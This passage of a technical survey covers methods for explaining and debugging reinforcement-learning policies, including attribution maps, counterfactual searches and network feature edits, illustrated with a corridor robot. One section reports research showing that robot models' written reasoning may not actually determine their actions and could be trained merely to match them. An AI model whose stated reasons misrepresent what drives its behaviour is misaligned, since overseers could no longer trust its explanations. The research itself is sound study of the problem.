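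Large errors point to places where the network's predictions haven't settled, which may not be where the robot misbehaves. Suppose the corridor robot has learned that standing still is worth 0. It stops, receives a reward of 0, and again predicts 0, so δ is 0. Vizarel would draw this stop as one of the smallest points on the map, even if stopping was a bad decision.

### Pausing, asking and editing

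*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) connects the question directly to a repair. The tool works on a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* The user pauses the game, scrolls back to the frame where the trouble started, and asks "Why did" the character take that action or "Why didn't" it take another, which the user picks from a menu.

The software answers by filling a template with the results of several computations. It collects states with nearly the same expected return (within about 5%) and reports the two features that most often accompany the chosen action in those states. It looks up the learned probability of a bad outcome and converts it into a word such as "probable" or "certain". To report the character's current goal, it simulates the next two seconds and picks the part of the reward that grows most. For "Why didn't" questions, it compares the chosen action with the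 user's alternative and searches for a change in the state that would make the policy choose the alternative.

The two reported features are common when the robot stops, but they may not distinguish stopping from moving. If the corridor robot always drove through straight corridors, "the corridor is straight" would be true at every stop and could top the list. Hayes and Shah's minimiser would drop that predicate because it is also true when the robot is moving.

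The estimate of danger can be more revealing. In one of the bugs, the character runs into enemies when there are coins above it. The tool's explanation was that running right was certain to be safe. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi believe that an inaccurate learned model of the game caused this bug. If so, the explanation is useful because it shows the user that the policy's estimate of the danger is wrong.

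The user then corrects the explanation by using menus to change the relevant features, the best action (such as "jump right") and the goal (such as "kill an enemy"). The software builds a small practice environment that fits this description, tries the suggested action first, and rewards only the chosen goal. After the character has reached the goal three times, the software computes a new policy and copies it into all the states that match the user's features. This takes 5 to 30 seconds. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi had 13 people try such repairs.

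The speed depends on a compact, hand-designed state that contains a three-by-three grid of terrain and a few facts about the nearest enemy and the character. A state built from camera images has no such list of features to choose from. If the user chooses features that are too broad, the patch also changes behaviour that was fine. Two patches with contradictory goals can also interfere with each other.

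### Passing the question to language models

These tools expect quite different things from the developer:

| Tool | What the developer enters | What the software computes | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyExplainer | A click on an action | A path through a fitted decision tree | Rules drawn as a diagram |
| CAPS | Predicates and a short log | Clusters of states and the actions that link them | A labelled graph |
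| ASQ-IT | A start, an end and a constraint | A search through recorded runs | Video clips |
| Vizarel | A saved policy and its experience | Maps of states and prediction errors | Linked plots and images |
| Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's tool | A paused frame and perhaps another action | Feature counts and two-second simulations | An editable explanation |

In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the user types a question, and a language model called the coordinator picks an explanation method to suit it and fills in the method's settings. One method scores how much each input contributed to the action. Another breaks the expected return down by reward component and by time, and others simulate alternative behaviour. A second model, the explainer, receives the resulting plots and describes them in a few sentences.

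Some alternatives need only a formula. If the user asks for a more "conservative" policy, the coordinator chooses a number α below 1, and the software smooths the recorded actions:

$$a'_t = a'_{t-1} + \alpha\,(a_t - a'_{t-1})$$

With α = 0.3, a pump voltage that originally jumped from 2 to 6 would rise to 3.2 in the first step and to about 4 in the second. This suits a pump but not the corridor robot, which has no action between "forward" and "stop".

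Other alternatives need a new program. The user might ask, "Why don't we use an on-off controller instead?" A coder model writes the controller in Python and the software runs it. If it crashes, a debugger model reads the error message and tells the coder what to change. If it runs, an evaluator model checks whether it does what the user asked and sends any objections to the debugger. Kim and colleagues count the question as a failure if ten attempts produce no valid program.

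They tested the choice of method ten times on 90 questions they generated themselves. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 97.5% of the time when given a few worked examples in its instructions and 96.6% of the time without them. GPT-4o scored 96.6% and 95.7%. Most mistakes involved questions that fit more than one method, such as a request to "keep the same action". GPT-4.1 also filled in the settings without error. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well do better, but that would not make the explanation methods more faithful.

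Kim and colleagues tested the code by running ten questions seven times each, with and without the debugger. The debugger clearly reduced the number of attempts and failures. Without it, the coder often repeated the same mistake, typically one that made Python reject a value. The evaluator is also a language model, so it could approve a program that runs without errors but implements the wrong rule. For example, a developer who asks for a corridor robot that ignores everything beyond two metres should check that the program doesn't ignore everything closer instead.

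All of these tests come from process control. The policy sets the voltages of two pumps to keep water in a system of four tanks at the right levels, and its input is six numbers with obvious meanings. Kim and colleagues expect the approach to carry over to other fields but have not tried it on a robot, and nothing in the tank system resembles an obstacle. They judged the quality of the written explanations by inspecting examples themselves.

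### Reasons that a robot policy writes itself

TalkToAgent's sentences may misdescribe a plot, but the developer can look at the plot and rerun the calculation. Some newer robot policies generate explanations for their actions without any such calculation. A vision-language-action model takes camera images, often with an instruction in words, and outputs movements. Some of these models first generate a chain of thought, a short text about the scene and what to do. For example, a driving model might output text saying that a fallen tree blocks the lane, then change lanes. The same network produces the text and the steering, and training can make both look right without making the steering depend on the text.

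*Do What You Say* (2025) describes a "faithfulness gap" between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. Closing that gap would not be enough for debugging, because a robot can follow its written plan exactly and still be acting for some other reason. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally. The scene, the text and the action must agree if the text determines the action, but they can also agree when the network computes the action by a route that bypasses the text.

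Their study includes the most direct recent check on a driving model's own explanations. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models, on 200 scenes, one version from before reinforcement learning and one from after. A human annotator judged whether the two written explanations differed in substance and whether each one fitted the scene. They also measured which version's planned path was closer to an expert driver's. If the explanations determined the steering, better explanations should come with better paths. The link was weak and inconclusive, and the later version often planned a better path even when its explanation was no better or was worse. This is a correlation across scenes, so it can't establish what caused any particular manoeuvre.

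However, the reasoning text sometimes does affect the robot's actions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave a robot-arm policy in simulation a wrong instruction but the reasoning text for the correct one. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of success, though the policy's success rate was still 38.0 points below that of normal runs.

Foutter and colleagues then trained a driving model to keep its observations, reasons and actions consistent, using a second network to score how well they agreed. They also tested the model on edited images of rare situations. In the fallen tree example, the edit would remove the tree, and a model that had changed lanes because of it should now drive straight on. By their measure, the retrained model was 1.6 times as responsive to such rare scenes as a leading existing policy. The edited images are the more convincing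 evidence, because a model trained for consistency could also learn to write reasons that match its actions without acting on those reasons. A developer could run the same test on a corridor robot that wrote "I stopped because the door is closed" by opening the door and seeing whether the robot moves.

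## What does a "what if" question about a policy compute?

Opening a door to see whether the robot moves answers a "what if" question. Such questions can require three different computations. To answer "What if the robot had driven on?", the developer changes the action and works out the consequences. To answer "What would have to differ for it to drive on?", the developer searches for a changed situation in which the policy outputs another action. To answer "What could it have done earlier to avoid this?", the developer changes a series of past actions. Researchers call all these answers counterfactuals because they describe things that did not happen. An action the policy did not take is a counterfactual action, and an altered situation in which it would have output a different action is a counterfactual state.

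### Forcing the robot forward

For the corridor robot, the developer sets a simulator to the state in which the robot stopped, overrides the policy with "forward", and records what follows. Suppose 20 such runs give no collisions and a mean return of 8, while runs in which the robot stays put average 3 because it waits until the sun has moved and delivers late. In the simulator, stopping therefore lowered the mean return by about 5 points. These figures don't explain why the robot stopped, because the developer overrode the policy and so the runs contain no information about what the policy had responded to.

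Even the cost is uncertain. A collision costs 100 points, so if driving on carried a 5% risk of one, its mean return would be

$$0.95 \times 8 - 0.05 \times 100 = 2.6$$

and staying put would be the better choice. Yet 20 runs would still contain no collision about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). The developer would need 59 clean runs to push that chance below 5%. More runs are no help with obstacles that the simulator leaves out. If it models people as upright boxes, the simulated corridor has no feet below the lidar for the robot to hit. A policy trained in that simulator has never met such feet either, so the policy and the test can share the same blind spot.

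The developer also has to decide how long to override the policy. If the policy resumes control after one step, the robot will probably stop again a few centimetres further on, and the return will still be about 3. The return is 8 only if the override lasts until the robot has passed the patch.

Q(s, forward) also overrides the policy for only one step. If the training algorithm has learned Q-values, developers can compare them without simulation. But a policy that always picks the action with the highest Q-value stops only when "stop" has a higher Q-value than "forward", so the comparison only repeats the decision. It is more useful to check the Q-values against simulated runs. If the network predicts −20 for "forward", but runs with one forced step average 3, the network's estimate is badly wrong for this situation.

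### "Why not?" from a causal graph

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses a structural causal model to answer "why not" questions. The model is a set of equations that describe how some quantities influence others. A person first draws a graph of these influences and labels each arrow with the action that activates it. The chains of arrows end in the quantities that earn reward. During training, the software fits an equation to each labelled influence by regression on the agent's stored experience.

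In their example from the strategy game *StarCraft II*, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks. The software follows the arrows from each action and finds that both lead to destroyed enemy units and buildings. It then uses the equations to compute the conditions under which barracks would have been the right choice, which include having 3 supply depots. The agent has 1. The software discards whatever is the same in both cases and fills in a template. The printed answer is that a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The answer omits the current and required numbers of depots, which a developer would probably find more useful than the rest.

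The answer depends on the person having drawn the arrows correctly and on the fitted equations being accurate enough (for *StarCraft II*, Madumal and colleagues assumed that they were linear). It also depends on the agent pursuing its rewards sensibly, because the software never queries the policy network about the alternative. Madumal and colleagues tested the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. With linear regression, the predictions were right 95% of the time in *StarCraft II* but only 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the model can't handle accurately.

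For the corridor robot, an engineer would draw one chain of arrows from "forward" to the free space ahead to collisions, and another from "forward" to the remaining distance to the delivery. The engineer would draw no arrow from sunlight, because sunlight doesn't cause collisions. If someone asked why the robot didn't move, the software would output an explanation about preserving free space, which is a good reason to stop but not the reason this robot stopped.

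Later versions removed some of the manual work. According to *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), the follow-up *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaced the equations with a decision tree but kept a handcrafted causal model. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes a system that learns the causal model's arrows from data. Someone must still list the variables, just as a programmer must supply Hayes and Shah's predicates.

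### The nearest situation in which the robot moves

To find out what would have to differ, the software searches for a state s′ that is close to the real state s and in which the policy π chooses the desired action a′. A common way to write this is

$$s^* = \arg\min_{s'} \; d(s, s') + \lambda\,\ell\big(\pi(s'), a'\big)$$

The first term, d, is the distance between the two states. The second, ℓ, is a loss that grows as the policy becomes less likely to choose a′, and λ sets how much this counts against the distance. Suppose ℓ is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of "forward", and the software compares three versions of the corridor:

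| Version of the scene | Distance | Probability of "forward" | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 2 | Total, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch unchanged | 0 | 5% | **3.0** | 6.0 | 59.9 |
| Patch slightly dimmer | 3 | 60% | 3.5 | **4.0** | 13.2 |
| Patch gone | 8 | 95% | 8.1 | 8.1 | **9.0** |

With λ = 2, the search returns a scene with a slightly dimmer patch, and with λ = 20 it returns a scene with no patch. With λ = 1, it returns the original scene, in which the robot still stops. The developer therefore has to feed every answer back into the policy and check that the action changes.

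If a state consists of a few discrete values, the software does not need λ. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) starts from the real state and works outwards, changing one value by one unit at a time and querying the policy at each new state. This finds the connected region in which the action stays the same and all the nearest states in which it changes. In one test, a trained taxi agent was on the same square as its passenger and chose "pick up". The region contained only 3 states, which differed in the passenger's destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action, as it should. In a different task, an agent's decision to move forward held in only 2 states, which Elashkin and Grumberg take as a sign of a brittle policy.

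The search should return all the nearest states, because there are often ties. Suppose the corridor robot would drive on if the patch were one notch dimmer, or if it lay one grid cell further left. A tool that prints only one of these will make the developer think about brightness or about position, depending on how it breaks the tie. Whether a change counts as one unit depends on how the user has divided the state into variables.

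Ties also occur when a tool changes the policy. *BXRL* (2026) describes COUNTERPOL, a method that looks for the smallest change to the policy that would bring it to a chosen level of performance. Several changes can be equally small, and the one it finds may depend on the starting point.

### Generated images

A camera image has far too many pixels for this kind of stepwise search. Searching over the pixels with the formula can also find changes that alter the action but are invisible to people. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) instead trained networks to draw altered screens for agents that play Atari games.

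An encoder network compresses the screen into 16 numbers. A discriminator learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, while the encoder learns to make those predictions inaccurate. The 16 numbers should then describe the screen without the details that determine the action. A generator learns to rebuild the screen from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities, so it has to use the probabilities to draw the missing details.

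To get an altered screen, the software needs new probabilities to give the generator. Simply entering 100% for "move right" can produce unrealistic images, because the agent rarely outputs anything like that. The software works instead with the 256 numbers in the layer just before the agent's output. Another network, a Wasserstein autoencoder, compresses them to 128 numbers, in a space where small moves should still correspond to plausible states of the agent. Starting from the point for the real screen, the software moves gradually through this space to minimise

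$$\lVert z - z_0\rVert^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(z, a')\big)$$

where z₀ is the starting point and π(z, a′) is the probability of the desired action at z. This is a version of the search formula, applied to the agent's internal state instead of the image. The generator then draws a screen from the new probabilities and the original 16 numbers.

In one *Space Invaders* example, the altered screen lacks one enemy, and the action changes from "move left and shoot" to "move right". In *Seaquest*, where the player steers a submarine, one generated screen shows two submarines, which never happened in the training data.

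This procedure doesn't check whether the agent would choose the desired action when shown the finished screen. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, checked this for five agents and found that the agents chose the desired action for only 17% to 28% of the screens.

Their own method treats the task as a kind of translation. Other researchers had trained networks to turn photographs of horses into zebras while leaving the background alone. Huber and colleagues sort recorded screens by the action the agent took, then train a generator to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another. A discriminator penalises screens that look artificial, or that it would not assign to the desired action. A further penalty applies if translating the screen back fails to recover the original:

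$$\lVert s - G(G(s, a'), a)\rVert_1$$

Here G is the generator, and a is the original action. This penalty discourages needless changes. The method needs only screens and actions, not the agent's internal layers.

The agents chose the desired action for 46% to 70% of these screens. That is clearly better, but a developer would still have to discard a large share of them. The discriminator only learns to imitate the agent, so a screen can satisfy it without changing what the agent does. Some failures may also come from the test itself. The agents normally receive four successive frames, but the method generates only one, so Huber and colleagues copied it four times, which made the input in effect a frozen game.

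If the corridor robot's developer used this method, the generator would learn what scenes look like when the robot moves. If every bright patch in the log lay below a window frame, the generator might erase both the patch and the frame, and the developer would still have to alter each separately to find out which one mattered.

### Situations the robot could reach

The idea of a counterfactual state comes from supervised learning, where a typical question is what income would have got a rejected loan application approved. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the supervised learning definition doesn't carry over directly, because a robot's decisions form a sequence and depend on its goals and plans. Two states can look almost alike even when the robot would need many actions to get from one to the other, or could not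 get there at all.

In *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023), the software therefore searches for a sequence of actions A that leads from the present state x to one in which the policy chooses a′. It scores each sequence as

$$L = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S$$

R is the number of actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. F is 1 minus the probability that the policy itself would take those actions. For S, the software runs the sequence several times and computes how often the policy fails to choose a′ at the end. Low values are best for all three. (The paper says that the software minimises L but lists α, β and γ as −1, which makes sense only if it maximises L.)

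Suppose the corridor robot could steer around the patch in 4 actions, each with a 50% probability under the policy, and would then drive on in 9 of 10 simulations. With a maximum of 20 actions and all weights set to 1, the score is 0.2 + 0.94 + 0.1 = 1.24. The robot could also wait for 10 steps, with a 95% probability of "stop" at each. In 8 of 10 simulations, a cloud covers the sun and the robot drives on. This gives a lower score, 0.5 + 0.40 + 0.2 = 1.10, so the software reports that the robot would have moved if it had waited. This answer suggests that the light made the robot stop, but the software could find it only because the simulator included clouds.

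RACCER's search builds a tree of possible futures, each round extending a branch that either scores well or has been explored little. In two grid-world tasks, every state that RACCER returned was realistic and produced the desired action, while GANterfactual-RL's states produced the desired action in 58% and 46% of cases. But RACCER returned an answer for only 75% and 81% of the questions, while GANterfactual-RL always returned one. In the first task, Gajcin and Dusparic found that 80 of RACCER's 123 missing answers concerned actions that a well-trained agent would never take in that situation. A missing answer may therefore mean that the action is one a well-trained agent would never take, but a developer can't distinguish this from a search that stopped too early.

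*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compared these methods on a simulated bike-sharing network. The paper's version of GANterfactual-RL, adapted to work without images, took about 14 hours to train and then less than a millisecond per answer, but 18% of its answers broke basic rules, such as that a station can't hold more bikes than its capacity. The original RACCER needed no training and broke no rules, but took about 191 seconds per answer. A newer variant, RACCER-Advance, replaces the tree with an evolutionary search and took 35 seconds. All the RACCER variants need an environment that software can reset to any chosen state. Gajcin and colleagues had to add this function to the bike simulator, and a physical robot doesn't have it.

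A developer may not need to insist on reachable states. The robot can't erase a window frame, but a scene without the frame could reveal what the policy relies on. Elashkin and Grumberg include unreachable states for this reason. RACCER is better suited to someone who wants advice on what to do next.

### Rewriting the last few actions

Sometimes the developer knows that a run ended badly and wants to know which decisions led to it. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) describes a method for this. The developer writes a test for failure, such as "the car has hit another vehicle". The software returns to a point k steps before the failure and looks for a different sequence of k actions that avoids the failure.

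The software first tests each candidate sequence of actions by replaying the original random events, so that on a simulated motorway the other cars behave exactly as before, and it rejects any sequence that still ends in a crash. Then it varies the random events and counts how often the new sequence still works. It prefers sequences that pass this second test often, change few actions and only slightly, and leave the earlier actions alone.

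The software keeps these conflicting aims separate instead of combining them into one score. It uses an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II, which recombines and randomly changes a population of candidate sequences. The algorithm keeps those that no other candidate beats on one aim without doing worse on another. The developer gets several options, such as braking slightly two steps before the crash or changing lanes one step earlier.

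Gajcin and Dusparic ran a trained driving policy on the simulated motorway for 1,000 episodes, and it crashed in 247 of them. With k = 5, ACTER found alternatives for 89% of the crashes, with an average of 2.4 per crash. These avoided the crash about 85% of the time when the other traffic behaved differently. In a farming simulation, ACTER found a way to save every tomato plant that had died, but these alternatives scored 0 under changed weather in the results table, so they may have worked only in the exact weather of the original run.

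This method doesn't suit the corridor robot's stop. If the failure is "the robot is standing still", the software can avoid it by replacing "stop" with "forward", and the developer learns nothing. The method would be more useful if the robot had driven into a glass door. The answer might then be that turning left two steps earlier would have prevented the collision, and the developer could examine why the policy didn't turn.

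The motorway policy chose among five actions, but many robots set wheel speeds or joint forces on a continuous scale. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a method that trains a second policy to earn more reward while staying close to the recorded actions. In tests on insulin dosing and a simulated spacecraft landing, the method found better alternatives in more than half the cases.

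### Editing the image or closing the blinds

Suppose the corridor robot stopped because the preprocessing script turned a lidar ray lost to sunlight into a distance of zero. If somebody closed the blinds in the real corridor, the lidar would work again, the zero would disappear and the robot would drive on. But if the developer only dims the sunlit patch in the recorded camera image and reruns the policy, the robot still stops, because the zero is still in the lidar data. The developer might then wrongly conclude that sunlight didn't contribute to the stop.

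Both results are correct. Editing the image shows how the policy network responds when only that input changes. Closing the blinds shows what happens when a cause in the world changes, along with everything that depends on it. To predict the result of closing the blinds from a recording, the developer would need a model of how sunlight affects each sensor, such as a simulator that reproduces glare. A causal graph like that of Madumal and colleagues could also represent these effects if it included sunlight.

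If a policy has memory, the robot may have seen the patch in dozens of frames by the time it stops, and dimming the patch in only the last frame leaves the earlier ones in the network's memory. The developer should dim the patch in every frame in which it appears, then run the policy through the whole sequence again.

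## Which sensor readings or image regions did the policy respond to?

The corridor robot's developer would have to suspect the sunlit patch already to think of dimming it in a recording. Attribution methods work without such a guess because they score every input by how strongly it affects the policy's output. Software usually draws these scores over the scene as a heat map, called a saliency map. The basic ways to compute a score are to change an input very slightly or cover it up, and measure how the output changes.

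### Small changes

Gradient attribution measures how fast an output changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here x is the observation, xᵢ is one number in it (such as a pixel value or a lidar distance), and f is a single output of the network, such as the probability of "stop". The method is fast because one backward pass through the network gives the scores for all inputs.

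The scores describe only tiny changes, which can mislead a developer when the network strongly favours one action. Suppose the corridor robot's probability of stopping depends on the patch's brightness b, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(b - 0.5)}}$$

The robot stops with a probability of 98% when the patch's brightness is 0.9, and 2% when it is 0.1, the brightness of the ordinary floor. The patch's brightness therefore determines whether the robot stops. But the gradient at 0.9 is only about 0.18, compared with 2.5 at the borderline brightness of 0.5, because making a very bright patch slightly brighter or dimmer barely changes the probability of stopping. An input with a weak but steady influence could easily get a higher gradient score than the patch.

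Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that gradient maps of images are also hard to interpret, because the pixel changes a gradient describes often have no physical meaning.

### Covering part of the scene

Occlusion makes a larger change. The software masks one region, runs the network again, and subtracts:

$$S = q(I) - q(I')$$

I is the original image, I′ is the masked one, and q is the network's output for the action it originally chose. In the brightness example, replacing the patch with ordinary floor gives a score of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. The software moves the mask across the image and repeats the calculation at each position.

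The developer has to choose what replaces the masked region. A grey square adds a new colour and new edges, and a black square on a corridor floor might resemble a hole. With lidar, setting a distance to zero simulates an obstacle against the bumper, while setting it to the maximum range removes any obstacle from the reading.

Greydanus and colleagues blur a small region instead:

$$\Phi = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

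A is a blurred copy of the image, M is a mask that fades from 1 at the centre of the region to 0 further out, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Blurring works well for the ball in the video game *Pong*, because it makes the ball's position uncertain. It would work badly for a large patch of sunlight, because the middle of an evenly bright area looks the same after blurring and only the edges could get a high score.

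Their score also combines the changes in all the actions:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I')\rVert^2$$

where πᵤ stands for the network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. A region that affects only the choice between left and right can therefore score highly even when the robot stops. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found evidence that this matters. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and checked how much the maps changed. A map that describes how the network selects an action should change a lot when the output layer becomes random. The maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed relatively little, but they changed much more once the score used only the chosen action.

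Even with that correction, the map for a network that outputs Q-values can highlight regions that don't affect the chosen action. Suppose "stop" has a value of 3 and "forward" 1 with the patch present, and 5 and 3 without it. Masking the patch changes the value of "stop" by 2, so the patch stands out on the map, but the robot stops either way. In the Atari tests, most methods regularly highlighted the displayed game score, which is a good indicator of how well the game is going. SARFA, which measures the change specific to the chosen action, did not.

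An experiment with a planted cue also gives some encouraging evidence. Greydanus and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert player in three games. For some networks, they added pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most likely move, and for others they added random pixels there. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of network apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints. The hints were strong and in a fixed place, so a faint or moving cue might be harder to find.

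### Scores for lidar

For a robot that navigates by lidar, de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive Explainability*, used the plain gradient. Their simulated robot's lidar has 360 rays. The software divides the rays into 15 sectors and gives the policy only the shortest distance in each, along with the distance and direction to the goal. The policy outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. De Heuvel and colleagues differentiated only the forward speed v with respect to the lidar inputs L:

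$$\vec g = \left(\frac{\partial \pi(s)_v}{\partial s}\right)_L$$

A positive score means the robot would drive faster if the sector had more free space. If the policy works in metres and metres per second, a score of 0.3 means another 10 centimetres of space would raise the speed by about 0.03 metres per second. A negative score means the robot would drive faster if the obstacle were closer.

Across the scenes in the study, the vast majority of scores were near zero or positive, so the policy had generally learned to slow down as obstacles came closer. The sectors behind the robot had lower scores. In one example, the highest scores were concentrated on an obstacle blocking the way to the goal, while in a more crowded scene they were more spread out.

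Because pooling keeps only the shortest ray in each sector, one phantom ray can set the value for its whole sector. The score is also for the sector, so the developer still has to look up which ray was the shortest. An obstacle that made the robot turn without slowing down would get a score near zero, because the score doesn't include the derivative of the turning speed.

The display leaves out more information. The software drops the signs and rescales the scores in each scene:

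$$g^*_i = \frac{|g_i| - \min|g|}{\max|g| - \min|g|}$$

Scores of 0.4, −0.2 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0. So do scores of 0.004, −0.002 and 0, even though the lidar barely affects the speed in the second case. Users wearing a virtual-reality headset see a white outline around each object. Its thickness depends on the highest score among the rays that hit the object. The outline doesn't show whether the object slows the robot down or speeds it up.

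De Heuvel and colleagues tested the display on 24 people, who watched the robot drive among five objects for three seconds and then ranked the objects by their importance to the robot. The researchers compared each ranking with the order of the attribution scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.52 with the outlines and 0.42 without them. If there were no ties, the order of about 7.6 of the ten pairs of objects matched the order of the scores with the outlines, compared with 7.1 without them.

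The same scores determined the outlines and the correct answers. The study therefore shows that people could read the outlines, which de Heuvel and colleagues acknowledge was to be expected, but it provides no evidence that the scores identified what mattered to the policy. Random outlines with a matching answer key would probably also have helped people answer correctly.

With the outlines, participants' ratings of how well they could perceive, understand and predict the robot rose from 4.6 to about 5.5 on a seven-point scale. Drawing only the lidar rays raised the ratings by about as much. Neither display significantly affected ratings of trust.

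### Furniture and the edge of the floor

In *Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch*, Maruyama, Fukui and colleagues (2022) trained extra layers to produce the heat map. Their indoor robot uses a Q-network to choose between forward, left and right. Other software first recolours the camera image so that furniture, walls and floor each have one flat colour. With these images, a network trained only in simulation reached the goal in 8 of 10 real trials, compared with 5 of 10 for depth images and 1 of 10 for ordinary colour images.

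After training the Q-network, the researchers froze its weights and attached an "attention branch" that learns to predict, from the Q-network's image features, which action the Q-network will choose. The heat map is the average of the feature maps in the branch's last convolutional layer. It mostly highlighted furniture and the edge between wall and floor, and was fainter when the way ahead was clear. When the researchers changed the goal direction but kept the image, the highlighting moved to furniture on the side of the new goal. They conclude that the Q-network selects actions "while paying attention to obstacles".

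This conclusion goes beyond the evidence because the robot's action comes from the Q-network's final layers, which never receive the map. The branch might predict a left turn from the position of a sofa, while those layers respond to the free floor beside it. The maps were strongest on the left for left turns and on the right for right turns. The policy might be checking that side for obstacles, but the branch might just be marking the direction of travel.

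Maruyama and colleagues tested the maps by deleting the most highlighted areas first and measuring how quickly the branch became less accurate at predicting the Q-network's original action. Their maps did better than random deletion and VisualBackProp, an older method. It would have been more informative to run the Q-network itself on the altered images and check whether its action changed.

The recolouring also limits what the heat map could show. It would remove sunlight on a floor before the image reached the policy, unless the software mistook the sunlit patch for furniture. The developer could find that mistake in the recoloured image, without a heat map.

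### Features inside the network

A heat map can highlight a sunlit patch without showing whether the network processes it as an obstacle. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for this kind of information in a hidden layer of a network that plays CoinRun. In this video game, a character dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin in randomly generated levels. The network receives one small image at a time and has no memory. It outputs action probabilities and a value estimate, which is roughly the chance of completing the level because only the coin earns a reward.

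They used integrated gradients, a method that avoids the problem with the very bright patch. Instead of taking the gradient at one point, it adds up the gradients along a path from zero to the actual activations a:

$$\text{attribution} = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

F computes the value estimate from the hidden layer's activations. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate for zero activations. In the brightness example, multiplying the gradient at 0.9 by the brightness gives only 0.16, whereas integrating the gradient from 0 to 0.9 gives 0.975, almost the entire probability of stopping.

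Hilton and colleagues computed these scores for a few thousand frames. They reduced the layer's 32 channels to a smaller set of features using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table with combinations of a few patterns. They named each feature by hand after looking at the parts of the game images that activated it most strongly. One feature responded to buzzsaws, and others to coins or to enemies moving left.

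The trained network failed about 1 in every 200 levels. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw. The network had no memory of it, so the character jumped too far and hit the buzzsaw when it reappeared. In another failure, the intended landing platform moved out of view below the screen. Hilton and colleagues chose these failures by hand, so the examples don't establish how many failures the method can explain.

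The researchers also found cases in which the network responded to an object that wasn't there. In one frame, the character crouching against a mottled background activated the buzzsaw feature, and the value estimate fell from 94% to 85%. The error lasted only one frame and didn't affect the character's behaviour. The corridor robot's developer is looking for a similar error, in which the network processes a harmless pattern as an obstacle.

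To test whether they had interpreted the features correctly, Hilton and colleagues edited the network. If v is the direction in the layer's activations that corresponds to buzzsaws, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes that direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. They built P into the weights of the next layer, so that the rest of the network no longer received the buzzsaw feature. They did the same for enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the share of levels that each version failed, by the object that caused the failure:

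| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the network much worse at avoiding buzzsaws and no worse at avoiding anything else. This is strong evidence that the network used the feature to avoid them, because the researchers changed the feature and observed the behaviour. (The rise in collisions with enemies moving right is less surprising than it looks, since enemies can change direction.)

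The edit only partly removed the network's ability to detect buzzsaws. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate to 32.20%, and the edit caused only about 39% as large an increase. Further edits reached about 50% before they damaged other abilities. The network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws. A developer who removed a "bright patch" feature from the corridor robot might likewise find that it still stopped at some patches.

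The method may also work worst on the policies that developers most need to inspect. Hilton and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of levels, and two researchers rated what percentage of each network's features were interpretable. The ratings ranged from about 4% to 53% for networks trained on 100 levels, and from 70% to 96% for those trained on 100,000. The networks trained on 100 levels also completed fewer than two-thirds of new levels. Hilton and colleagues suggest that diverse training produces interpretable features, but they call this explanation "highly unproven", and the ratings were subjective. If it is right, a robot trained in only a few similar buildings would be more likely to learn a misleading cue, and its developer would find it harder to identify that cue inside the network.

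### Policies with a readable variable

Another approach is to build a policy that computes a variable people can understand on the way to its action. Qin and Zhao (2026), in *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, describe a robot whose policy has a "mode", a pair of numbers for safety and efficiency. An encoder compresses the lidar data into features z, a further network computes the mode m from z, and a low-level network outputs the action:

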